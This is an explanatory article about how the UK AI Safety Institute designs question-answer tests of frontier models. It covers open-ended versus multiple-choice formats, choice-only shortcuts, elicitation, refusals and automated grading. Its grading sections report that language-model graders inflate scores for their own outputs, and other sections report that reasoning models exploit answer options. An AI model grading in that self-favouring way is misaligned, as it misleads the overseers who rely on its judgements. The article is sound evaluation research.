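# What the UK AI Safety Institute Learned from Building Question-Answer Tests of Frontier AI

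## The 2024 post and its case against relying on multiple choice

The UK AI Safety Institute (AISI) is a British government body that tests advanced AI systems for capabilities that could do serious harm, in areas such as biology, chemistry and cyber attack. It was renamed the AI Security Institute, also AISI, on 14 February 2025. By May 2024, according to AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024), its technical team had grown to more than 30 researchers and it had made its testing software, Inspect, open source. By October, AISI had reported results for four large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, and had run several pre-release tests.

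One of AISI's tools was the question-answer (QA) evaluation, which asks a model a fixed set of questions and scores its written answers. *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) lists question sets first among AISI's techniques. In September 2024 AISI published *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, by Friederike Grosse-Holz and Ole Jorgensen, which describes how it builds these tests. The post doesn't give its day of publication, but it appears in AISI's list of posts between entries dated 19 and 25 September.

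The advice comes from practitioners' experience with hundreds of question-answer pairs over several months, and is not presented as a study. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen published no model scores or test questions, and they redacted the two worked examples in their sample grading prompt. Outsiders can follow their reasoning but can't check it against results, so most of the evidence for or against the advice has to come from other people's later experiments.

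Their method has five steps. Evaluators first write questions relevant to a risk model, which describes who might cause harm with an AI system, how, and which model capabilities they would need. They then write grading guidance that defines correct, partially correct and incorrect answers to each question. Next, they search for the prompts, tools and settings that bring out a model's best performance, which is known as elicitation. An automated grader, itself a language model, scores the answers against the guidance. Finally, the evaluators collect a human baseline, which is the score a chosen group of people gets on the same questions.

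### Why AISI preferred open-ended questions

The best-known question-answer tests of language models are multiple choice, but Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen say that AISI relied more on open-ended questions. These have no answer options, and many differently worded answers can be correct. The answers AISI collected typically ran from 100 to 400 words. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen say that multiple choice is easy to score, but that evaluators get a much more complete picture of a model by asking open-ended questions as well.

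Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen give two reasons not to rely on multiple choice, each in a single line. Open-ended questions resemble the way people use AI systems in chat, and with multiple choice, a model can find the right answer by ruling out the wrong ones. For the second reason, they cite a 2024 paper by Laurent and colleagues, which introduced a test called LAB-Bench, and add no figures of their own.

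They also cite Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, for the fact that free answers are harder to grade. Biderman and colleagues, who maintain a widely used software library for testing language models, describe what they call the Key Problem. The same idea can be worded in many ways, so a grader has to recognise when two sentences mean the same thing. The best automatic tools for that are language models, which are also what is being tested. Evaluators can pay people to grade, which is slow and expensive, or use a model or a formula, which introduces its own errors. Or they can restrict the possible answers until a simple program can check them, most commonly by using multiple choice.

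Biderman and colleagues also offer some support for the argument from realism, although the AISI post does not cite them for it. They observe that popular knowledge tests look more like exams for humans than like real use of language models, and they urge evaluators to design tests that mirror the intended use. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) give a rough measure of the mismatch in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, citing a 2023 analysis of shared ChatGPT conversations in which only 7.2% of the tasks resembled multiple-choice questions.

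Multiple-choice questions don't resemble real use, but that alone is a fairly weak argument against them, because a test need not resemble what it measures. If multiple-choice scores rose and fell with the quality of models' free answers, evaluators could use the cheaper format and lose little. The case against multiple choice therefore depends on whether providing options changes what the test measures.

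### What the options give away

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) formally define the difference between open and multiple-choice tests in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*. A question *Q* has a set of correct answers, which may be very large. In an open test, the model sees only *Q* and must produce a member of that set. In a multiple-choice test, it sees *Q* with one correct answer *a* and several wrong ones, *w*₁ to *w*ₙ, and must pick out *a*. These are different tasks, and a model could pick out *a* by using some regular difference between right and wrong options that has nothing to do with the question.

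To see how large such differences are, Chandak and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option without seeing the question. Where a benchmark had its own training set, they used that; otherwise they trained the model on one half of the test and scored it on the other. On MMLU, a test of 57 subjects that draws on real human examinations, the model chose correctly 39% of the time, against 25% for blind guessing. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten options instead of four, it reached 41%, against 10% for guessing. With the extra options, the model's lead over guessing grew from 14 percentage points to 31. A language model wrote many of the added wrong answers, and Chandak and colleagues suspect that machine-written options are easier to tell from correct ones. On MMMU-Pro, a test with pictures, the trained model scored 51% without seeing either the picture or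 the question.

A pattern of this kind is a choice-only shortcut, which lets a model pick the right option without using the question. AISI named a related but different flaw, in which a model finds the answer by ruling out the three wrong ones. Such a model has normally read the question and may know a good deal about the subject, but it can't come up with the answer unaided. The choice-only result shows that the options alone carry information about which is right. Without the special training, the same Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone, still more than double the guessing rate but far below 41%. The 41% score measures how well a model can separate right options from wrong ones after practising on that test's options, which models under evaluation normally haven't done.

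A more direct test is to ask whether multiple choice gives credit for the questions that a model can really answer. Chandak and colleagues did this on MATH, a set of competition problems, because a rule-based program can check free answers there and so provide the truth. They took the responses of another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to the hardest problems and compared several scoring methods with the program's verdicts, problem by problem. Their yardstick was Scott's pi, which corrects agreement for chance:

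π = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Multiple choice scored 0.26. About 85% of its errors were false positives, meaning that the model picked the right option for a problem it could not solve without the options. The best results came from a method called answer matching, in which the model answers freely and a second language model checks whether that answer means the same as a reference answer. Even a very small matcher, with 1.7 billion parameters, scored 0.97.

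In one variant, the model had to judge each option separately as true or false. It scored about 50% in total, close to the 52% from answer matching, yet the agreement on individual problems was only 0.43. The test gave nearly the right total but credited many of the wrong problems, which matters to anyone who wants to know what a model can do and not just its score.

### A case from biology

AISI researchers soon faced the problem in one of their own fields. WMDP-Bio is a public multiple-choice biology test whose questions serve as a harmless stand-in for knowledge relevant to biological weapons. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used it to test whether removing relevant texts from training data keeps models from gaining this knowledge. Seven of the paper's ten authors list AISI as an affiliation. Another is Stella Biderman, whose earlier paper the AISI post cites.

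The test is easy to game. Always choosing the longest option gets 46% of the questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues then gave three open models (Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout and OLMo 2 32B) the options without the questions, and the models scored between 50% and 55%. All three were right on the same 405 of the 1,273 questions, while three independent random guessers would all be right on about 20. The researchers removed those 405 questions and named the remaining 868 WMDP-Bio Robust.

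| Model | All questions | 405 shortcut questions | 868 robust questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on unfiltered data | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Strong data filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |
| Weak data filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |

The model trained on ordinary data scored 30 percentage points higher on the shortcut questions than on the robust ones. Its overall score of 52.8%, taken alone, would make it seem more knowledgeable than it was.

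Surface cues such as length do not explain the whole gap, however. If they were all a model needed for the 405 shortcut questions, a model that had never read the relevant biology should do about as well on them as one that had. But the strong filter lowered scores by 24 points on the shortcut questions and by fewer than 9 on the robust ones. Biological knowledge evidently helped with the shortcut questions, perhaps because a model that knows the field can tell which option states a true fact, whatever the question was. Some of the 405 may also be easy. The procedure for removing questions that a model can solve without reading them also removes some that measure knowledge.

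O'Brien and colleagues kept using multiple choice after this. They call it a standardised and scalable way to measure a model's knowledge, and a practical one for their models, which had not been trained as chatbots. They used the robust subset and also a version of the test that never shows the model the options together. In that version, the evaluators compute the probability the model assigns to each answer separately and take the most probable as its choice.

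### Whether models use the shortcuts they have

A model that can answer without seeing the question may still use the question when it has one. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, tested whether models do this. They took 820 questions from six commonsense datasets and arranged them in pairs. Both questions in a pair have the same two options, such as "the sun" and "the rain", but the right answer to one is the wrong answer to the other, so a model that looks only at the options can do no better than chance. They tested twelve models on the pairs and on the original questions. If some models ranked high because of shortcuts, they should have ranked lower on the pairs, but the ranking barely changed. Kendall's tau, which measures how far two rankings agree and equals 1 when they are identical, was 0.88 or 0.91, depending on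 the number of worked examples in the prompt.

Chandak and colleagues accept that models do not always exploit such shortcuts. The stable ranking of the twelve models offers a body like AISI limited reassurance. The models date from 2023 and early 2024, and the ranking only shows that no model gained much more from shortcuts than the others. AISI wants to know whether a model has reached a level of ability that matters for some risk, and the ranking would not change if the format raised every model's score by ten points.

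The picture changes with newer models that reason at length before they answer. Raman and colleagues ran 27 models on 15 benchmarks, with and without options, and defined a measure of exploitation. Take *k* as the number of options, *A*_MC as accuracy with the options in view, and *A*_FT as accuracy on free answers:

*E* = (*A*_MC − 1/*k*) − *A*_FT × (*k* − 1)/*k*

A model that knows some answers and guesses blindly at the rest has an *E* of zero. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly in free text. With four options, blind guessing on the remaining 40% should raise its score to 70%. If it scores 80%, *E* is 0.10, and seeing the options has helped it answer ten more questions per hundred correctly than it would have by blind guessing.

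They found that multiple choice remained a good guide to free-text performance as long as the models did their reasoning before they saw the options. Large models that could reason with the options in front of them tended to score well above their free-text level. In some runs, the researchers replaced one of the options, sometimes the right one, with "no other option is correct", which made elimination risky and reduced this advantage. This is probably the closest thing to a direct test of AISI's worry about ruling out answers, and it supports the worry. Restricting reasoning to before the options appear is also hard with the models that matter most, because a reasoning model cannot choose a letter without reasoning again once it sees the options.

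Some of the reasoning that models use to answer from the options alone looks legitimate. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave twelve models only the options and studied the written reasoning of three of them. All twelve clearly beat chance, and GPT-5 got 56% on a set of school science questions. Sometimes the reasoning was shallow, as when a model chose 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often the models recalled facts, discarded options that were false in themselves, or tried to infer the question. When a model guessed at a science question, its guess matched the real one 83% of the time if it also chose the correct answer, but only 9% of the time if it chose a wrong one. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer, and the three researchers treat it as soft evidence. Still, it is consistent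 with the drop that O'Brien and colleagues saw on their shortcut questions, and it suggests that a choice-only score overstates how much of a test is worthless.

### What multiple choice still has in its favour

A one-line program can grade a letter, and two evaluators with the same answers will always get the same score. This is an advantage over any method in which a person or a model has to interpret prose, but it applies only to the last step, grading. Biderman and colleagues tested an older model, GPT-NeoX-20B, on easy science questions in two common set-ups, both with fully objective grading. The model scored 72% when they compared the probabilities of the answers one by one and 27%, roughly chance, when they listed the options and asked for a letter.

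Some researchers would rather fix multiple choice than abandon it. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) used rules from educational testing to audit twelve multiple-choice benchmarks for shortcuts, badly written questions, and questions that appear online verbatim or nearly so. They count a question as having a shortcut only if models can solve it from the options without inferring what it asked. This excludes more legitimate strategies, such as working out the question from the options. They also found that earlier repairs tend to create new faults. For example, the extra options in MMLU-Pro lowered scores, but some are implausible, and some questions now have more than one right answer. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) proposes mixing each question's options with plausible answers to neighbouring questions, which makes the choice harder and keeps the grading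 exact.

Multiple choice saves less money than one would expect. Chandak and colleagues added up the cost of testing 17 models and found that answer matching cost no more than multiple choice, and less with some matchers. Most of the money goes on generating the answers, and models write more when they are given options. They tend to solve the problem first and then, if no option fits, start again or go through the options one at a time. Switching from multiple choice to answer matching also changed how the models ranked and lowered scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, by more than 20%.

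These results favour removing the options, but they do not cover the kind of question AISI was writing. Answer matching needs a question with a single correct answer, apart from differences of wording. Chandak and colleagues had to discard more than half of MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond to get such questions, because many questions made sense only with their options. An AISI question has many acceptable answers, each a few hundred words long, so there is no single reference text to match them against. For tasks with several valid answers, Chandak and colleagues suggest rubric-based graders, similar to what AISI built, but they did not test any.

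## Writing the questions and getting a model's best answers

Dropping the answer options stops a model from picking the right one without using the question, but a question can still be too easy for a correct answer to imply anything, or hard for reasons unrelated to the risk. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen use four criteria to avoid both faults: relevance to a risk model, the perspective of the person asking, clarity, and originality.

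### Four tests for a question

To judge a question's relevance, evaluators ask what they would learn if a model answered it correctly every time. Ideally they would start from a detailed risk model, work out which capabilities would let someone cause the harm, and write questions about those. In practice AISI developed the questions and the risk models together. The team used scores on early question sets to see where to model risks in more detail, then updated, regrouped and added questions based on the more detailed risk models.

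Revising a risk model after seeing the scores is sensible when nobody yet knows which capabilities matter, but the people revising it may also change which scores they consider worrying. Setting the threshold beforehand would guard against that. AISI said in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) that it eventually wanted to tie each capability threshold to a set of evaluations and define in advance which results would exceed it.

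Perspective means deciding who is asking. Evaluators might build a common misconception into a layperson's question, or combine several fields of research in a sophisticated user's question. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen say they often saw questions turn out "exam-like" instead of close to real use. An examiner has usually picked out the relevant facts and put them in the right terms, but someone stuck in the middle of a task may not know which facts matter. A model that handles the exam-like version well may not notice that this person's premise is false. AISI suggested taking prompts directly from recorded conversations between inexperienced users and AI systems as one remedy.

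The question and the grading guidance have to match. If the guidance requires at least two of five listed items, the question must ask for two. Otherwise a model that gives one excellent answer loses marks for omitting a second it wasn't asked for. The guidance should also leave out facts the question doesn't ask for. If the question asks only for the name of the current UK prime minister, the guidance shouldn't include when they were elected, because an automated grader may mark down an answer that doesn't give the date. Adding instructions to make a question easier to grade also makes it a little less realistic, since real users rarely say how many items they want.

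An original question is one that a simple internet search won't answer and that a model is unlikely to have met in training. Otherwise a correct answer may show only that the model has memorised it. Outside evaluators can rarely inspect the training data, so they rely on writing new questions and keeping them secret. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends keeping questions or answers private for this reason. The network's members are the United Kingdom, eight other countries and the European Union. When memorised content is itself dangerous, AISI asks for it directly and checks whether the model gives a substantive reply.

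### Grading guidance and partial credit

In their sample grading prompt, Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen tell the grader to treat the guidance as exhaustive and to use no outside knowledge, so a good answer that the expert did not foresee can score nothing.

AISI tries to catch such answers before it finalises a test. People, AI systems or both answer the draft questions, and the team then revises each question and its guidance, usually over two or three rounds. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen take difficulty in grading as a sign that the guidance needs work. If an expert has read the answer and the guidance and still can't choose a grade, the guidance probably doesn't cover the point that would decide it. The score may then depend partly on who did the grading. The trial rounds can't catch everything, because a stronger model may later give a valid answer that didn't come up in them.

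Guidance that defines partially correct answers also makes the scale finer. AISI wants scores to rise as continuously as possible with capability, and Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen cite *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) to explain why. Researchers had reported "emergent" abilities that seemed to be absent in small models and to appear suddenly in larger ones. The paper argues that the scoring produced most of these jumps.

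Suppose a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability *p*, independently of the others. An evaluator who accepts only a perfect answer will record an average score of *p*⁵, while one who counts wrong digits will record an average of 5(1 − *p*).

| Chance of getting each digit right | Perfect answers | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 17% | 1.5 |
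| 0.9 | 59% | 0.5 |

As the underlying skill improves in equal steps, the number of wrong digits falls steadily, but the all-or-nothing score rises from almost nothing to more than half. Schaeffer and colleagues saw this pattern when GPT-3 models of different sizes did arithmetic. Accuracy on the longer answers jumped with size, but the same outputs improved smoothly when scored by the number of wrong tokens, or short pieces of text. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, they also found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, exact match with the target text and multiple-choice accuracy. The multiple-choice finding gives AISI another reason to prefer open-ended questions.

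Later work has disputed how much this explanation accounts for. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models at successive points in their training. Performance on MMLU rose sharply once the training loss, a measure of prediction error, fell below a certain level, even when the paper scored the probability of the right answer instead of counting right answers. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) also used a continuous measure, and found that the results of models that had learned addition fell into two separate clusters.

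Another objection concerns a formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used, which divides the range of scores by the typical change in score from one model size to the next. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The formula yields 8.5, too low to count as emergence, even though the score rises 70 points between the last two models.

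So partial credit may give early warning of a new capability, but evaluators can't count on it. With only three grades, a model can also improve a good deal while its answers are still graded "incorrect". Whichever side of the dispute is right, partial credit helps evaluators distinguish a model whose answers are nearly right from one whose answers are entirely wrong.

### What to do about refusals

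Suppose a model faces 100 questions, refuses 20 and gets 40 right. It scores 40% on all the questions and 50% on those it attempted. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen often find it useful to separate the two figures, because models may decline for different reasons. A model may lack the tools or information to answer, or it may have been trained to respond that way, for example by answering a question about emotions with "I am only a language model".

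Without refusals, the model would score between 40% and 60% on the full set, depending on how many of the refused questions it got right. The 50% figure is a good estimate only if the refused questions are about as hard for the model as the others. That is doubtful in biology, where models tend to refuse the questions that look most dangerous.

By 2026 refusals were common enough to change which model ranked first. In April, SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risks, assessed two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a set of questions about practical work with human pathogens, the later version scored 64.7% and refused almost none. Two models scored higher on the questions they answered, but GPT-5.4 had refused 35% of the set and Claude Opus 4 more than 90%. If SecureBio had counted refusals as wrong answers, Opus 4 would have scored below 10%. Opus 4 also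 scored higher than the later version on the molecular biology questions it answered, but it refused more than half of that set.

Smaller refusal rates can also change how models rank. On SecureBio's open-ended test of rare expert knowledge, GPT-5.2 scored 56.2% and GPT-5.4 scored 57.2%, excluding the roughly 16% of questions that each refused. The new version scored 53.2% and refused only 4.9%. If refusals counted as failures, the two older models would score about 47% and 48%, below the new one.

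Wang, Xu and colleagues, in *BioSecBench-Function* (2026), found the same reversal when AI agents analysed biological data. Claude Opus 5 led with 50.3% when they excluded refusals, but Grok 4.6 led by 44.1% to 42.3% when they counted refusals as failures. They also ran Claude Opus 4.8 in two software set-ups. With refusals excluded, it scored 100% on one group of tasks in the first set-up and 58% in the second, because in the first it refused tasks that it attempted and failed in the second. Wang and colleagues conclude that no simple correction will recover a model's capability from such scores.

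Deciding what counts as a refusal is difficult. In AISI's sample prompt, refusals get their own grade. That grade also covers reluctant answers that suggest a safer alternative, and the grader must choose it when in doubt. Yet SecureBio found that refusals sometimes contained part of the solution. On one planning task for agents, GPT-5.5 stated a refusal in every run but often went on to meet many of the scoring criteria. An evaluator who counts such answers as refusals and excludes them will miss help that a user would have received.

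The cleanest solution is to test a version of the model that has not learned to refuse. SecureBio had access to one for its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). This "railfree" version set a new high score on an agent task that the launch version refused outright. Outside evaluators need the developer's cooperation to get such a version, and its score measures the model's underlying ability, which an ordinary user may not be able to reach.

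### Getting a model's best answers

A model may also perform below its ability because of a poor prompt or missing tools. According to research cited in AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (2025), better elicitation can improve performance as much as training with five to twenty times the computing power.

Elicitation can inflate scores as well. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen point out that anyone can get 100% by putting the answers in the prompts, but that score doesn't measure how the model handles unseen questions. Milder forms of this mistake are easy to make by accident. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts on 50 questions, and every prompt gives the model a 50% chance of answering each question correctly. The best-scoring prompt will get about 63% by luck alone.

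AISI divides its questions into three sets. It takes the worked examples for its prompts from a training set and compares prompts, tools and settings on a validation set. It then runs the best combination on a test set that it did not use to choose that combination.

Splitting the questions makes the final score less precise. As a rule of thumb, the International Network suggests using two to five questions for exploration, 70–80% of the set for tuning and 20–30% for the final score, though it says the absolute number of questions usually matters more. With 300 questions, this split leaves 60 to 90 for the final score. If a model gets half of those right, its score has a standard error of between 5 and 6.5 percentage points.

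Models also give different answers to the same question between runs, so AISI typically collects five answers per question, in both tuning and the final test, and averages their grades. In the example of the 20 prompts, this would lower the score of the prompt that won by luck from about 63% to about 56%. By December 2025, when AISI published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it normally repeated each task ten times.

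An average score reflects what a user can expect from asking once, without being able to judge the reply. A user with more expertise could ask several times and keep the best answer. If a model has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly on each try, the chance of at least one correct answer in five independent tries is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen accept that best-of scores may be more informative under some risk models, but warn that the highest-graded answer may just be the one that best exploits the grader's weaknesses.

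AISI tunes its methods for each model separately. Some models respond particularly well to worked examples, while others are sensitive to temperature, the setting that controls how random the output is. The International Network argues that only the grading must always stay the same when models are compared, so their prompts can differ. A prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about what that model can do.

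AISI spends more time trying to get a model's best answers when new techniques appear, when the model comes from an unfamiliar family, or when early results suggest that it could beat the previous best. Relying on early results is risky, because if a capable model does badly with the first prompts, AISI may never do the extra work that would have revealed its ability.

### Whose best answers?

AISI does the elicitation once, using whatever tools and techniques seem likely to help, though ideally it would repeat it for each kind of user with only those that such a person could realistically get. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen call this a compromise. They reason that it estimates the upper bound for highly skilled actors, and that tools now limited to experts may soon reach ordinary chat interfaces. But it undermines their effort to write questions from a particular user's perspective. The evaluators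 may write a question as a novice would ask it and then let the model answer with an expert's tools, in which case the score doesn't show how good an answer the novice would have got.

AISI returned to this problem in its July 2025 protocol, after finding that elicitation methods were often inconsistent and transferred poorly between models and tasks. Under the protocol, researchers should establish a baseline, choose the type of analysis, run a pilot study, and find and fix egregious failures. They should also report techniques that didn't work so that colleagues don't repeat them. AISI also proposed using elicitation to represent malicious actors with different technical skills, subject knowledge and computing resources. This is close to the ideal it had set aside in 2024, though it published no scores for separate kinds of actor with the protocol.

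A score that AISI gets with the best methods it has tried may be an upper bound for people with worse methods, but someone with better methods could score higher. In October 2024, AISI said that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to be near the ceiling of what a well-motivated actor could achieve. AISI acknowledged in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it may still be underestimating that ceiling, because it often could not fine-tune the models (train them further for the task), did not give them as much computing power as they could use when answering, and did not always build special software around them.

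In 2026 AISI reported that limiting a model's computing power by capping its tokens can make it look less capable than it is, especially on long tasks. The cap also affects question-answer tests. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*, results on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, improved by around 22% as the token budget rose to five million.

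## Grading the answers and comparing them with human experts

AISI has five answers to each of hundreds of questions, which is far more text than it could pay experts to mark. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen therefore use the automated grader for most of the marking and have experts grade a smaller number of answers to check its grading.

### One answer through the grader

AISI redacted its own examples, so this example uses a harmless question from *Skewed Score* (2025), a later AISI paper by Dubois, Coppock and colleagues: During the Second World War, which part of their aircraft did statisticians decide to reinforce? Suppose that, under the grading guidance, an answer is correct if it names the areas without bullet holes and explains that aircraft hit there did not come back, and partially correct if it names the areas without that explanation. Now suppose a model names the areas and then adds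 three paragraphs about wartime engineering.

The grader receives the question, the guidance and the answer in one prompt, with general instructions and two graded examples. It reasons step by step about how good the answer is, then ends with one letter: C for correct, P for partially correct, I for incorrect or N for no answer. Here it should find that the answer has the right areas but lacks the explanation, and end with P. The three extra paragraphs shouldn't help, because they earn no credit under the guidance.

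In the prompt, Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen call the respondent "the scientist", even when the answer comes from a model. They also tell the grader not to be pedantic about wording, so "the undamaged parts" would be an acceptable substitute for "the areas without bullet holes". An answer that contains none of the points in the guidance counts as incorrect.

The most important rule is that the guidance must be exhaustive, because the grader then only has to look for what the experts listed. Chandak and colleagues have good evidence for dividing the work this way, at least for short answers. On their competition mathematics problems, the large model DeepSeek V3 reached a chance-corrected agreement of 0.72 with the true grades when it judged correctness by itself, and 0.98 when it could compare each answer with a reference. They also note that comparison is sometimes the harder task. If a question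 asks for any network that contains a loop, checking a drawing for a loop is easy, but deciding whether it is equivalent to a reference drawing is much harder. AISI's guidance partly avoids this difficulty because it can list what an acceptable answer must contain instead of giving a single reference answer.

However, the rule can let mistakes through. The grader is supposed to give an I to any critically misleading answer, but a grader that uses no outside knowledge has little basis for calling a mistake misleading if the guidance doesn't mention it.

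N covers clear refusals, doubtful refusals, and cases where a person or model declines to answer because they don't know. When AISI counts only attempted questions, a model that admits it doesn't know will therefore look better than one that guesses wrongly and gets an I.

### Reliability

Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen check how often the grader agrees with an expert (reliability) and whether it tends to mark down human answers or those of particular models (bias).

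The percentage of answers on which grader and expert agree can overstate the grader's reliability, because two graders will sometimes agree by luck, and often if most answers deserve the same grade. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives the example of two observers who each label ten items 0 or 1 and agree on six. Fourteen of their twenty labels are 0, so labels paired at random would match about 56% of the time. Their 60% agreement is hardly better than chance, so Krippendorff's alpha, the measure AISI uses, is only 0.095.

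Alpha compares the disagreement between graders with the disagreement that chance would produce:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Like Scott's pi, it is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, but it can account for the order of the grades. Confusing "correct" with "partially correct" is a smaller mistake than confusing "correct" with "incorrect", but a plain percentage of agreement counts them equally.

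Suppose an expert and an automated grader each give ten answers 4 Cs, 3 Ps and 3 Is, and agree on eight of them. Together they give 8 Cs, 6 Ps and 6 Is. To get the ordinal distance between two grades, Krippendorff adds up how often the graders used those two and any in between, subtracts half the combined count for the two end grades, and squares the result. The distance from C to P is (8 + 6 − 7)², or 49, and the distance from C to I is (8 + 6 + 6 − 7)², or 169.

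If both disagreements are between C and P, the average distance between the two grades for the same answer is 2 × 49 / 10, or 9.8. The average distance between two grades drawn at random from all twenty is 61.9. Alpha is therefore 1 − 9.8/61.9, or about 0.84. If both disagreements are between C and I, the average distance for the same answer rises to 33.8 and alpha falls to about 0.45.

| Both disagreements are between | Plain agreement | Alpha, ignoring order | Ordinal alpha |
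|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and partially correct | 80% | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Correct and incorrect | 80% | 0.71 | 0.45 |

For finished question sets, Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen typically saw alpha values of 0.75 to 0.90, depending on where the answers came from. Social scientists commonly rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.8 and draw only tentative conclusions from values between 0.667 and 0.8. The upper part of AISI's range meets that standard, but the lower end supports only tentative conclusions. The post doesn't identify the sources on which the grader did worst, or explain how AISI handles N, which has no natural place on a scale from incorrect to correct.

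### Why bias needs its own check

An imperfect grader can still be useful if its mistakes cancel out. Suppose a model and a group of experts each give 200 answers, and half of each set are correct. If a grader wrongly passes 10 answers and wrongly fails 10 in each set, both scores will still be 50%. A second grader with the same 90% accuracy might wrongly pass 20 of the model's answers and wrongly fail 20 of the experts', which would give the model 60% and the experts 40%.

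A grader's mistakes don't always cancel out, even when it treats every source alike. If it marks one in ten correct answers wrong and one in ten incorrect answers right, a true score of 50% stays at 50%, but one of 90% comes out as 82%. The ranking stays the same, but the gap shrinks from 40 points to 32.

To check for bias, AISI compares the share of each source's answers that experts grade correct with the share that the automated grader grades correct. With enough answers, this comparison would catch both of these distortions.

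### What made the grader better

Rewriting the grader's prompt improved AISI's grading the most. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen report that step-by-step reasoning and worked examples helped significantly, and that reading the grader's mistakes helped them see what to change in the instructions. Grading each answer several times and taking the most common grade helped less and cost more. Five repeats were often enough, and returns diminished steeply after ten. Changing the temperature and other sampling settings made no notable difference. They expected fine-tuning to help too, given suitable data. They published no figures for any of this.

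It makes sense that repetition helps less than a better prompt. If a grader choosing between two grades has an independent 80% chance of being right each time, the majority of five gradings will be right about 94% of the time. But if it misreads the guidance in the same way every time, repetition gives the same wrong grade.

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) also reports that simple graders with a rubric performed as well as or better than more complex methods in several fields. In another study from RAND, the American research organisation that published the harness, the best grader with a single rubric matched or beat a small pilot group of non-experts at a tiny fraction of the cost. However, the study reports average errors of 9 to 25 percentage points.

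A grader that works well on a weak model's answers may fail on those of a stronger model, whose mistakes may be subtler. When AISI evaluates a new system, experts typically grade 50 of its answers for each question set, and the team compares their grades with the automated ones. If the grader looks unreliable or biased, AISI has to revise it. As with elicitation, AISI sets some answers aside while tuning the grader, to check whether the improvements carry over to them.

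### Do graders favour their own answers?

Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen found no evidence that a grader favoured its own outputs. They contrast this with recent work on more subjective grading. Clear guidance may explain the difference, since it leaves little room for a grader's preferences.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested whether models still favour their own outputs when the grading criteria are objective. Twelve models produced outputs and judged them, on tasks where a program could determine the correct verdict. One benchmark contained instructions such as using no commas, and the other asked for code that had to pass a series of tests. The researchers measured how often each judge passed outputs on criteria they had actually failed. They then divided the rate for the judge's own outputs by the rate for outputs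 of unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

Most judges had ratios significantly above 1 on the code. GPT-5's was about 20, even though it was the most accurate of the twelve, with 97% of its verdicts right. Part of this could be because strong models make mistakes that are harder to spot, but when Pombal and colleagues compared outputs of similar difficulty, GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in the three hardest groups. The effect was weaker for the simple instructions, where eleven of the twelve ratios were above 1 but only two significantly so.

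So objective criteria don't guarantee a fair grader. AISI may not have overlooked a large bias, though, because a ratio of 20 can arise from very low error rates. The effect of self-preference on total scores is more relevant to AISI, and Pombal and colleagues measured it on HealthBench, a test of medical chat with human-written criteria. After adjusting for each judge's general leniency, they found that GPT-5 raised its own score by between 4 and 5 points out of 100, and the small model Gemma 3 4B raised its own by almost 11. The other ten judges shifted their own scores by less than 3 points in either direction. These figures may be somewhat low, because the researchers had no true grades for HealthBench and instead used the majority vote of five models from the same families as the judges.

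A check on 50 answers would probably miss a bias of 4 percentage points. If the expert and the grader disagree on whether an answer is correct in 5 of the 50 cases, the difference between their totals has a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points, even when the grader is fair. Combining several question sets would make the estimate more precise, but Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen don't say how many answers their finding is based on or which model did the grading. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask evaluators to name the grading model and report its agreement with experts. AISI's finding is believable for large biases, but it is weak evidence about smaller ones or about later grading models.

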